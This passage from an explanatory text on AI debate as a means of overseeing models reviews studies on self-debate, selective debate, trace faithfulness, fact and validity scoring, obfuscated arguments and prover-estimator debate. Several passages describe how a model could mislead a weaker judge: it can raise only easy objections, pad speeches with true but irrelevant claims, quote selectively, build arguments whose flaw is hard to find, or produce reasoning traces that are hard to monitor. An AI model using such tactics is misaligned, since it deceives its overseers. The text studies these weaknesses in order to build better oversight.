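| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.8% → 32.3% | 32.8% → 34.1% | 33.6% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.1% → 52.4% | 52.8% → 54.2% | 52.9% → 57.7% |
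| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% → 56.3% | 54.2% → 56.7% | 53.6% → 61.6% |

Self-debate training helped most in discussion, which is the situation it imitates. After ordinary training, discussion left Qwen3-8B slightly less accurate than a vote, but after self-debate training, discussion raised its accuracy almost 5 points above the vote.

The column for answering alone is more relevant to internal debate, and the gains there are 1.3 to 3.6 points. Self-debate training used up to twice as many answers per problem, which may explain part of the gains. Two of the four problem sets are exams with only 30 questions, but each counts as much towards the average as the set of 500 questions.

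The trained Qwen3-8B also did better with a larger vote than with discussion. It scored 65.0% by voting over 32 answers per question on the three smaller sets and four on the largest. The vote took more computing than the discussion on most sets, but it needed no exchange of arguments.

### Using self-criticism to decide when to debate

Self-criticism can also help decide whether a question is worth debating between several models. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) first measured the effect of debating every question. On medical exam questions, a single answer from Gemini 2.0 Flash used 653 tokens on average, while a debate using Liang and colleagues' system used 4,034. The debates corrected 11.9% of all answers but turned another 6.6% from right to wrong. They did not change whether the other 81.5% were correct.

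Their alternative starts with a prompt that asks the model to:

- answer the question and explain its reasoning
- make the case for a plausible alternative
- choose a final answer and state its confidence in each side

A program then extracts 41 features from the question and the response, such as hedging words, contrasts and readability. A small neural network combines these features with the model's stated confidence into a score, and a score below 0.7 triggers a full debate. Confidence alone was a poor guide because the model was often very confident in wrong answers. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets and tested it on six others, including these three:

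| Questions | Single answer | Debate on every question | Selective debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 76.6%, 653 tokens | 81.9%, 4,034 tokens | 82.0%, 1,300 tokens |
| Professional exams | 86.8%, 764 tokens | 89.5%, 3,348 tokens | 89.2%, 1,010 tokens |
| School mathematics | 71.3%, 618 tokens | 76.4%, 3,446 tokens | 84.8%, 1,025 tokens |

On school mathematics, selective debate was much more accurate than constant debate because it changed far fewer answers from right to wrong. Debating every question would have corrected 19.1% of all answers and made 14.0% wrong. Selective debate corrected 16.2% and made only 2.7% wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.3% to 84.8%.

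Fan and colleagues also report that up to 95.9% of the network's decisions were beneficial. That figure comes from a set of questions about images on which debate rarely changed anything, and never debating would have scored 95.1% by the same standard. The network's advantage was much larger on school mathematics, where it scored 91.4% and never debating would have scored 80.9%.

The method depends on visible signs of doubt. Fan and colleagues explain that on the professional exams, the network skipped some useful debates because the wrong answers sounded fluent and confident. Ada's argument for test B has the same problem. It is short and confident, and its figures are correct, so the network might well skip the debate with Ben.

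### What is missing without an opponent

In self-play debate, each copy gains by exposing the other's mistakes, but in an internal debate the objection and the answer it challenges are in the same response and share one reward. Training therefore makes objections more common only if responses that contain them tend to score better.

Unlike the critic in the July 2026 training runs, an internal critic gains nothing by calling a correct solution wrong, because the model loses the reward if the critic talks it out of a correct answer.

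But that protection depends on rewarding correct answers, as all the training described in this section did. If the model were instead rewarded for a weaker judge's approval, training would favour objections that made the final answer more convincing. The model could raise weak objections that it can easily answer and leave out the strong ones. For the judge, such an internal debate would be close to consultancy, because no independent opponent could point out what was missing.

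Another difficulty is that both sides share one context. Two separate copies can each form an answer before reading the other's, but in a trace the model writes every objection with its earlier reasoning in view. If Ada's trace begins with her mistake about positive results, the critic she writes next may accept the mistake and argue about the price of the tests instead. Self-debate training partly avoids this problem because the model writes its first eight answers separately, but a mistake that appears in all eight will never be debated.

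It is unclear how much these weaknesses matter in practice, because the experiments in this section did not compare an internal debate with a debate between two copies of the model with the same judge.

### Can a judge assess a reasoning trace?

A judge first has to be able to read the trace. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw traces. When OpenAI's model solved a well-known mathematical problem in May 2026, the company released a summary of the model's reasoning that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. Such a summary may give the final argument but omit the objections the model considered.

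Even a complete trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that cast doubt on this:

- Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning.
- A laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones in 2025, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.
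- A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had very little effect on the answer.

Many of the steps in the last study did affect the answer, so traces still have some value. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed also accept that findings from small open models may not apply to the latest commercial ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects earlier critical results from Apple as a product of obsolete training, and maintains that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. But newer models don't necessarily have more revealing traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

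A judge can still assess the arguments in a trace on their merits. If Ada points out in her trace that false alarms affect how far to trust a positive result, that is a good point whether or not it influenced her answer. But the judge can't tell from the text alone whether the objection affected the model's answer. Someone with access to the model could test this by deleting the objection, letting the model continue from there and checking whether its answer changes.

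## Scoring the facts

Facts are usually the easiest part of a debate to score, because a judge can compare them with outside evidence. The standard method is to check a speech one claim at a time. This works well for simple figures, but it can give a misleading speech a perfect score.

### Checking one claim at a time

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the speech into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own. Replace words such as "it" so that every claim makes sense by itself.
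2. Set aside opinions, and any conclusions that the speaker draws from the other claims.
3. Look for evidence on each remaining claim, either in a source that both sides accept or through a web search.
4. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims checked.

In the screening example, the evidence is the data sheet:

| Debater | Claim | Data sheet | Mark |
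|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Test B finds 95% of cases | 95% | Supported |
| Ada | Test A finds 90% of cases | 90% | Supported |
| Ben | Test A gives false alarms to 2% of healthy people | 3% | Contradicted |
| Ben | Test B gives false alarms to 8% of healthy people | 8% | Supported |

Ada scores 2 out of 2 and Ben scores 1 out of 2.

Ben's score depends on how the scorer splits his speech into claims. He also mentions 9,900 healthy people, a correct figure that nobody disputes. Counting it would give him 2 out of 3. Counting his 594 extra false alarms as well would give him 2 out of 4, but it would penalise him twice for one mistake, because the 594 follows from the 2%. Two scorers can compare their results only if they split speeches by the same rules.

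Scoring facts also requires a rule for unverifiable claims. A speech with six supported claims, two contradicted ones and two unverifiable ones scores 60% if the unverifiable ones count and 75% if they don't. Leaving them out encourages debaters to make claims that nobody can check, while counting them penalises debaters for true claims that the search found no evidence for. Counting them seems better in a debate, because debaters can choose claims they have evidence for.

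Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) automated most of this procedure in *Long-form factuality in large language models* with a system called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). A language model splits a long answer into claims, rewrites each one to make sense alone and drops those that are irrelevant to the question. It then searches Google and checks whether the results support each claim. FActScore, a method from 2023, had already split biographies into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

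Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human annotators on about 16,000 claims and found that they agreed on 72%. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. Many of the disagreements were therefore human mistakes, so the 72% understates SAFE's accuracy. But the comparison can't reveal mistakes that SAFE and the annotators both made.

SAFE ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, so a current one might do better with the same procedure. But the claims it checked came from biographies, where most facts are uncontroversial. Debaters pick their claims to win an argument, and they can sometimes do this without saying anything false.

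### True claims that mislead

Ben could raise his score to 4 out of 5 without correcting his mistake by adding three true claims: the service plans to screen 10,000 people, it has two tests to choose from, and test A misses some cases. SAFE's relevance check would probably keep these claims, since they are all about the choice between the tests.

Padding pays even better under the overall score that Wei and colleagues used. They wanted to reward long, informative answers, so they combined two quantities. One is P, the share of claims that are supported. The other is R, the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, with a maximum of 1. The score is

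2PR / (P + R).

With a target of four claims, Ada has P = 1 and R = 0.5, so she scores 0.67. The padded version of Ben's speech has P = 0.8 and R = 1, so he scores 0.89. The formula makes sense for an encyclopedia article, where readers want many facts, but in a debate it would reward Ben for telling the judge things that everyone already knows.

Ada gets a perfect score, but both her figures favour test B, and she leaves out the false alarms, which favour test A. Checking her claims individually cannot detect this omission, because both claims are true.

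One remedy is to list, before reading the speeches, the facts that a fair comparison needs, and then score each debater on how many they mention. For the screening tests, these would be the four percentages in the data sheet. Ada gives two and Ben gives the other two, one of them incorrectly, so the judge hears about all four. Debate has this advantage over consultancy because each debater has a reason to mention what the other left out. But a fact that helps neither side may never come up.

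Most topics don't come with a four-cell table of the facts a fair account needs. Somebody has to choose those facts, and a judge who knows less than the debaters is poorly equipped to do so.

### Giving important claims more weight

A plain share also treats every mistake as equally serious. Ben's mistake exaggerates the difference in false alarms, but test B does give more of them. If the data sheet had given test A a false-alarm rate of 9%, test A would have given 99 more false alarms than test B, and Ben's false 2% would have reversed the result. He would score 1 out of 2 in both cases.

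A scorer can allow for this by weighting each claim according to how much the conclusion depends on it. One way to estimate the weight is to remove the claim, or replace it with a different plausible figure, and see how far the conclusion changes. The fact score is then

total weight of the supported claims / total weight of all the claims.

In the padded version of Ben's speech, the scorer might give his two percentages a weight of 0.45 each and divide the remaining 0.10 among the three additions. His score would then fall from 0.80 to 0.55, close to his score before he padded the speech.

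Even a weighted average is too high if the argument needs every one of its claims. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59% (0.9⁵), although the average is 90%. If the five claims are instead separate reasons for the conclusion, the other four still support it when one is false. The scorer therefore has to work out how the claims fit together before choosing the weights. When every claim is necessary, the lowest mark may be safer to use than the average.

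Weighting also brings personal judgement into the fact score, which was supposed to need the least of it. A judge who likes a debater's conclusion can dismiss the debater's false claims as minor. Setting the weights before anyone checks the claims makes this harder, and so does having different people set the weights and check the claims.

### Checking quotations automatically

When a debate is about a text, a program can check the quotations. It searches the source for the exact words quoted, usually ignoring small differences such as spacing, and shows the judge whether it found them. The result doesn't depend on how persuasively the debater writes. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. relied on tools of this kind in their debates about stories and articles hidden from the judge.

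However, the program confirms only that the words are in the source. If a report contains the sentence "Test B is the better choice if false alarms do no harm," Ada could leave out the condition, quote only "Test B is the better choice," and pass the check. The program would also reject an accurate paraphrase if she put it in quotation marks, so a failed check doesn't prove that the claim is false.

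Even complete sentences can mislead if the debater quotes selectively. *Arguing for the Truth* describes the judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues as relying on the debaters' arguments and the excerpts the debaters chose to reveal. An opponent can respond with excerpts the first debater left out. The program could also show the judge the sentences before and after every quotation, which would expose Ada's shortened version. A person or a model would still have to decide whether the passage supports her claim.

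### Six model judges that agreed with one another

The quickest way to score facts is to ask a model for one overall mark instead of scoring each claim separately. Touché, a competition for software that works with arguments, shows how unreliable this can be. In its 2025 debating task, eight systems each debated 100 topics with simulated users. They wrote 4,000 replies in total, retrieving arguments from a database before each one.

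Annotators then decided whether each reply satisfied four principles of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice. Roughly, a speaker should give the right amount of information (Quantity), say only what is true and supported by evidence (Quality), stay relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner).

Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, compared these official labels with the marks of six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2024 or 2025. They measured the match with F1, which is high only if a judge approves most of the acceptable replies and few of the others. The competition's baseline judge found every acceptable reply, apparently by approving everything:

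| Principle | F1 of the baseline judge | F1 of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.73 | 0.29–0.71 |
| Quality | 0.38 | 0.21–0.29 |
| Relation | 0.87 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Manner | 0.68 | 0.66–0.68 |

The models matched the official labels worst on Quality, the principle closest to fact quality. About 24 in every 100 replies were officially acceptable on Quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six models on this principle, approved about 88 in 100, but only 16 of those 88 were officially acceptable. A reply it approved was therefore less likely to be acceptable than one picked at random.

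Yet the six models largely agreed with one another. The correlations between their scores for Quantity, Quality and Relation ranged from about 0.65 to 0.91, and models from the same company agreed especially closely. Miyaguchi and Johnston also estimated each judge's accuracy statistically from how the judges agreed, without using the official labels. On Quality, these estimates averaged 0.69, while the average official F1 was 0.24. The two numbers measure different things, but the first alone would have made the judges look fairly reliable.

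These results don't prove that the models were bad at recognising false statements, because the official Quality label covers more than truth. In one debate, a simulated user argued that the Earth is round, and GPT-4.1, which was supposed to challenge the user, replied with more evidence for the same claim. The reply's main claim was true, but the annotators failed it on all four principles because it took the user's side. All six models passed it on all four.

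The annotators and the model judges also seem to have given high scores to different kinds of reply. The annotators rated every reply from the organisers' own debating system acceptable on Quality, but only 2% to 31% of the replies from each of the six systems that the DS@GT team entered. The model judges, on average, scored the DS@GT systems higher than the organisers' system. If the F1 figures cover all 4,000 replies, the organisers' system wrote about half of the replies that were acceptable on Quality, so the judges' low scores for that one system could explain much of the mismatch.

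The judges had little chance to check the evidence in any case. The prompt that Miyaguchi and Johnston print for them contains the topic and the arguments but has no place for the material the system had retrieved. The DS@GT systems were also instructed not to include specific citations. A judge could therefore assess whether a reply sounded well supported but could not check it against its sources.

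Miyaguchi and Johnston recommend replacing the single Quality mark with separate ones for factual accuracy, support from evidence, valid reasoning and usefulness in the debate. Wang and colleagues' InspireDebate already marks facts separately. Separate marks would at least show whether two judges disagree about a fact or about what they are supposed to be marking. The developers would still need to test the judges on some claims with known answers, since agreement between judges can't reveal a mistake they all make.

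### Judges who already have an opinion

Human judges bring their own beliefs to disputed facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps. The researchers recruited 68 people in the United States as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, and the researchers took the correct answers from experts who had checked the claims against scientific articles. One of the 121 claims was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical masks do.

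Each judge gave a first answer and then spent three rounds with either two debaters or a single consultant, all played by GPT-4o with access to reference sources. The judge could ask questions before giving a final answer. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table shows accuracy before and after:

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
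| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. The difference was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptical judges, though the 4.7-point difference could be due to chance. Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about 7 points. The two groups' results differed mainly because consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptical judges more accurate.

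The mainstream judges who began with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. Randomly assigned answers put consultancy at a disadvantage here too.

Debate worked less well on people who were sure of a wrong answer. Judges who started with low confidence in a wrong answer switched to the right one in 61.5% of debates, compared with 33.3% for those who started with high confidence. Rahman and colleagues also compared the judges' final confidence with their results using the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than a constant 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

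The published conference version adds a study in which people judged claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

These judges each decided on one claim per debate, whereas a fact score combines the marks for several claims. Suppose a judge marks each claim correctly 70% of the time, whether it is true or false. A speech with only true claims would then score 70% on average, and a speech with one true claim and one false claim would score 50%. Ada's and Ben's correct scores differ by 50 points, but on claims this hard the judge's scores would differ by only 20 on average. If someone can look up a claim, checking it directly against the evidence is clearly better than asking judges what they believe after a debate.

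Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with models. Without further instructions, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, about as often as the people were. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, did about as well at 70.7%, although GPT-4o still played the debaters. When given the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of a real participant, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew about this profile and 77.3% if they didn't. It's unclear why the profile helped so much.

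With profiles, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges more often after consultancies (64.7% of the time, up from 52.2%), but not after debates (66.1%, compared with 67.9% without profiles). Two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on about 58% of true-or-false questions, so after debates the model and the people agreed only a little more often than their accuracy alone would explain. For judging debates, a profile therefore seems useful to a developer who wants a more accurate judge, but not to one who wants to predict people's verdicts.

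The debaters argued mostly over evidence. Two models searched the transcripts for persuasion strategies. Both detected conflicting evidence in 67% of the cases where debaters used GPT-4o's sources to argue before a judge, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants. Both found a debater pointing out an inconsistency or a fallacy in only 7% to 8% of the debate cases, so the judges had to notice most of the faulty reasoning themselves.

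## Scoring logical validity

A judge scores validity by assuming that the claims are true and asking whether the conclusion could still be false. The judge checks whether each claim is actually true when scoring facts.

### Testing a single step

The test has three parts:

1. Write down the conclusion and the premises the debater gives for it.
2. Add any premise the debater relies on without stating it.
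3. Look for a situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. If there is one, the step is invalid.

A situation that shows an argument is invalid can be imaginary or real. An open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective explains that a deductive argument with true premises and a false conclusion must be invalid. Any other combination of true and false statements can occur in both valid and invalid arguments.

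Ada's step has that combination. She argues that a positive result from test B is more trustworthy because B finds 95% of cases and A finds 90%. For 10,000 people, the data sheet gives these results:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people who test positive | 90 | 95 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 297 | 792 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 23% | 11% |

Her step is invalid because, although both her percentages are true, a positive result from test B is less than half as likely to be correct.

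Ben's step is valid because his 594 follows from his own percentages. Marking his logic wrong because the true difference is 495 would penalize him again for the wrong percentage, which has already lowered his score for facts.

Counting only the steps each debater spells out, Ada scores 0 out of 1 for validity and Ben scores 1 out of 1.

### Premises nobody stated

These scores depend on what the judge adds in the second part of the test. Suppose the judge decides that Ada assumed both tests give false alarms equally often. Her conclusion follows from that premise. If both had a 3% false alarm rate, for example, 23.3% of A's positive results would be correct and 24.2% of B's. Her logic gets full marks, but the premise is false, so the same mistake lowers her fact score instead.

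Ben's speech also leaves out a premise. He argues that the health service should choose test A because it avoids 594 extra false alarms, but that follows only if avoiding them matters more than finding five more cases. His whole argument is valid if the judge supplies this premise, but otherwise only his arithmetic is valid.

A generous judge could make any argument valid by adding the premise "if all this is true, then the conclusion is true", so judges need a rule for which premises they may add. The simplest is to ask the debater. When that isn't possible, a judge could add only premises that the debater would clearly accept and that don't contradict the shared evidence. Under that rule, Ada's step stays invalid because she can see on the data sheet that the false-alarm rates differ.

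### Asking a judge directly

The quickest way to score validity is to show a model the argument and ask whether it is valid. The main danger is that the model will approve an invalid argument because its conclusion is plausible. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of language models, which overrate the validity of arguments that fit real-world knowledge.

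SemEval, a yearly competition for language software, tested this in 2026 with syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises about groups of things. Some had believable conclusions and some didn't. For example, "Some fish are penguins, and all penguins are birds, so some birds are fish" is a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion.

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) tested three open models, each with four prompts, on 960 of these syllogisms. In a representative run, the twelve combinations of model and prompt were right 79.5% to 89.0% of the time. A majority vote among five combinations was right 93.4% of the time, and it did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions (90.2%). Ada's argument belongs to that group, since it sounds reasonable to trust the test that finds more cases.

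These were mid-sized models from 2025, so the best current ones may make fewer mistakes. Syllogisms are also much simpler than speeches, because both premises are stated and nothing else is included, although another part of the competition required systems to separate relevant premises from irrelevant ones.

### Checklists of fallacies

A judge can also check the argument against a list of named fallacies and mark it down for each one it contains, which gives the debater a reason for the mark. Ada treats the chance that a sick person tests positive as if it were the chance that a person who tests positive is sick. This mistake is on many such lists as "confusion of the inverse".

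But a list of fallacies can't include every error, so an argument that matches nothing on it may still be invalid. Many lists also include faults that have little to do with validity, such as insulting the opponent. Debaters can also misapply a fallacy's name. If Ben cited an epidemiologist, Ada might accuse him of an "appeal to authority", although an expert's opinion is reasonable evidence about epidemiology. Judges could guard against this by requiring anyone who names a fallacy to describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

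Naming a mistake in advance doesn't reliably prevent it either. One of Akinfaderin and Diallo's prompts included a worked example of a believable but invalid syllogism and named the bias it illustrated. The model Llama 4 Maverick had a bias score of 10.11 with this prompt, against 3.83 with a prompt that had examples but no step-by-step reasoning. The prompts differed in more than the warning, and neither was a full checklist, so this is only indirect evidence.

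### Translating the argument into formal logic

A prover, a program that checks formal logic, avoids the bias because it works with symbols and doesn't use beliefs about what they stand for. Akinfaderin and Diallo had a language model translate each syllogism into formulas, then passed the formulas to a prover called Z3. The program first checks that the premises don't contradict each other, because in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. It then looks for a situation in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false, as a person does in the test above. If none exists, the argument is valid.

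The team also tried a combination, in which the five-way vote decided most cases and the prover decided only those where the vote was 3 to 2:

| Method | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% | 91.9% | 93.4% |
| Prover alone | 50.5% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 74.7% |
| Vote, with prover for close votes | 95.6% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 93.5% | 94.3% |

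On its own, the prover rejected almost half of the valid arguments, mostly because of translation errors. One syllogism began "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass. The model translated it as "no humans are made of glass". A mistake like this nearly always makes a valid argument invalid, but rarely does the reverse.

A scorer should therefore trust the prover's "valid" verdicts more than its "invalid" ones. On a set split equally between valid and invalid arguments, these results mean that a "valid" verdict is right about 96% of the time and an "invalid" verdict only about 67%. Making the model fill in a fixed form reduced unusable translations from about 22% to almost none, but a properly completed form can still mistranslate the argument.

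Combining the majority vote with the prover did best, but only narrowly. The vote was close on 76 of the 960 syllogisms. The prover overturned the majority on 30 of these, correctly on 19 and wrongly on 11, for a net gain of eight correct answers.

The prover seems mainly to have corrected the vote's tendency to label arguments valid. Akinfaderin and Diallo take the fall in the competition's "content effect" from 3.39 to 2.85 as a sign that it corrects the bias towards believable conclusions. But as *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, that figure averages two gaps in accuracy, one between believable and unbelievable arguments and one between valid and invalid ones. A judge that labels too many arguments invalid gets a bad score even if believability doesn't affect its answers, which is why the prover alone scores 26.28. In the table above, adding the prover to the vote cuts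 the gap between valid and invalid arguments from about 5 points to under 1, while the gap due to believability stays at about 1 point.

A less demanding option is to have a model read the formal version and judge validity itself. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that small models given both the original text and a logical notation reached up to 90% accuracy, with less bias.

Translating an argument into formal logic still requires choosing unstated premises. In everyday speech, "all roses are flowers" suggests that there are some roses, but in modern logic it would be true even if there were none. Akinfaderin and Diallo found seven syllogisms in the dataset whose validity depended on this, saw that the organisers had labelled all seven valid, and added a rule that the subject of every such premise exists.

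Even that rule misses cases. In one syllogism, every rose is a flower and no flower is a tree, so some trees are not roses. The organisers count it as valid. The prover rejected it, and Akinfaderin and Diallo blame the translation, but a faithful translation would also fail under their rule. The rule guarantees that roses and flowers exist but not that trees do, and if there are no trees, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. So the verdict depends on whether someone adds the assumption that trees exist before running the prover.

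### When the premises only make the conclusion likely

Most arguments in a debate, even good ones, would fail a test of logical validity. For example, "This patient tested positive, so she has the disease" is invalid if the test can give a false positive. It is more useful to score how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

For the screening tests, this strength has an exact measure. Divide the chance of a positive result in a sick person by the chance of one in a healthy person:

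- Test A: 90% / 3% = 30
- Test B: 95% / 8% ≈ 12

A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 30 for test A and by about 12 for test B. The odds before the test are 1 to 99, so a positive result raises them to 30 to 99 (a 23% chance) with test A and to about 12 to 99 (11%) with test B. Neither result proves that the patient is sick, but the result from test A is much stronger evidence.

Few debates provide such numbers, so a judge usually has to estimate strength. *SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) described an early system for this, in which model judges list the reasons for a debater's claim and score each one for how well it supports the claim and how credible its source is. They do the same for reasons against the claim, and a weighted sum gives a final mark from 1 to 10. Such marks are hard to check, because nobody can say what makes an argument a 7. Asking the judge for a probability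 would be better, because people can later compare the probabilities with how often the conclusions turn out to be true.

The scorer must also decide which standard to apply to each argument. Philosophers disagree about whether deductive and inductive arguments are really separate kinds, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *deductive and inductive arguments*. One suggestion there is to drop the division and consider only which standard to judge an argument by. In a debate, the debater's own wording can settle which standard applies. If Ben presents his 594 as a calculation, it should follow exactly. If Ada says that test B will "probably" save lives, she only has to show that it is likely.

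### One flaw in a hundred steps

So far the judge has had one step to examine. Suppose Ada now supports test B with a cost model of 100 steps, all of which have to be right, and one of them is wrong. Both debaters know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but every step looks plausible, so neither can tell which one is wrong.

If one of the 100 steps in Ada's argument is wrong, a score based on the share of correct steps would give her 99%, even though her conclusion doesn't follow. Ben can only say that one of the steps is wrong, with a 1% chance for each.

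The judge could check steps at random. The table shows what the judge learns if every checked step is correct, starting from an even chance that the argument contains one flaw or none:

| Steps checked | Chance of having found the flaw, if there is one | Judge's confidence that there is no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 53% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 90 | 90% | 91% |

To be reasonably sure, the judge has to check almost everything, and the debate has saved very little work.

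The obfuscated arguments problem arises when a debater defends a wrong answer with an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate. It became prominent in 2020, when *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) reported that human debaters could often build such arguments in debates about physics problems before human judges. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. This soon produces a collection of substantial claims, some of them false, and the opponent can't say which.

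A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. Two honest arguments from the physics debates each contained about 30 claims before the debaters had laid out half of the reasoning. The biggest disagreement over any of the smallest claims was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of such a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect. A dishonest opponent can also respond to any correct argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

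They suspect the problem is common because experts rarely reach their conclusions through the reasoning they would have to explain to a layperson. A physicist with long experience of similar problems may see at once that an answer is wrong but be unable to find the flaw in an unfamiliar 100-step argument for it.

The prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues avoided this problem only because Bob could always tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Suppose Alice instead claims that some enormous number has no factors, and splits the possible factors into two ranges. Bob can prove her wrong with a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. But he can't say which range contains a factor without finding one, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers of this size. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could see that Alice's argument is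 of an odd kind, but the physics arguments had nothing similar to alert a judge.

One solution is to write out the whole argument instead of dividing it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) proves that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent who uses vastly more. However, somebody has to write out every step in a form that a person can judge, which is feasible for 100 steps but perhaps not for a large piece of software.

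### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the division into smaller claims but no longer expect the opponent to find the flaw. The opponent only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. With Ada as the prover and Ben as the estimator, the debate runs as follows:

1. Ada answers the question, and Ben gives a probability for each possible answer, yes or no. Ada receives a small reward in proportion to the probability he gives hers.
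2. Ada says whether Ben's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Ben gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. These new figures imply a probability for the larger claim. If it differs from Ben's earlier one in the direction Ada predicted, she gains points. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
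5. Ada chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that as the current claim.
6. When the claim is small enough, the judge decides whether it is true, and this verdict replaces Ben's new figures in the scoring.

Ben loses as many points as Ada gains. The points at stake grow with every round, so a debater whose lie is caught in a later round loses more than the lie could have gained in an earlier one.

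In the 100-step case, Ben can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is 99% likely to be right, which is consistent with his view that Ada's conclusion is false. If Ada picks a step and says his 99% is too low, the judge will find the step correct 99 times out of 100, and she gains 0.01 each time. The other time, she picks the flawed step and loses 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. Under the older rules, Ben would have had to name the flawed step himself and would nearly always have failed.

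In practice Ada would have to divide the 100 steps in stages, for example by halving them about seven times, because Ben has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. If she presented 100 subclaims at once, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations.

### What the theorem guarantees

The proof compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn. Let d be the number of levels of division and ρ a measure of how fragile the argument is. An honest prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. If the estimator plays well, a prover that answers some questions wrongly can earn at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error. Playing well takes more computation than the prover uses, but not enormously more. Training should therefore lead the prover to answer correctly.

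The main restriction is fragility, measured by ρ. If 1% doubt about each subclaim can cause at most 4% doubt about the conclusion, ρ is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. The majority would disappear only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong, so ρ is 4. If Ada presents all 100 steps of her argument at once, 1% doubt about each step can mean certainty that one of them is wrong, so ρ is 100.

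This hurts honest provers. Even if all of Ada's steps were correct, a dishonest Ben could claim that each had a 1% chance of being the flawed one, and he would lose only a hundredth of a point if caught. A larger ρ can allow for this, but it makes the reward for honesty so small that training would need a huge number of debates to detect it. When every subclaim has to be true, the theorem doesn't guarantee faster training than with an opponent who challenges subclaims at random. The method is therefore better suited to a conclusion supported by many separate pieces of evidence than to a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit proofs in a form that a program can check.

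The original version of the theorem defined fragility in a way that made the main result wrong. A July 2026 revision corrects the definition and the proof.

The method also assumes that the honest prover has the right answer to every subclaim it introduces, that the judge is right about the smallest claims, and that the estimator has access to the same knowledge as the prover. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the method to other researchers, and in the discussion Irving explained that the prover and estimator should be the same model or similar ones, so a copy is the safer opponent, as in self-play debate.

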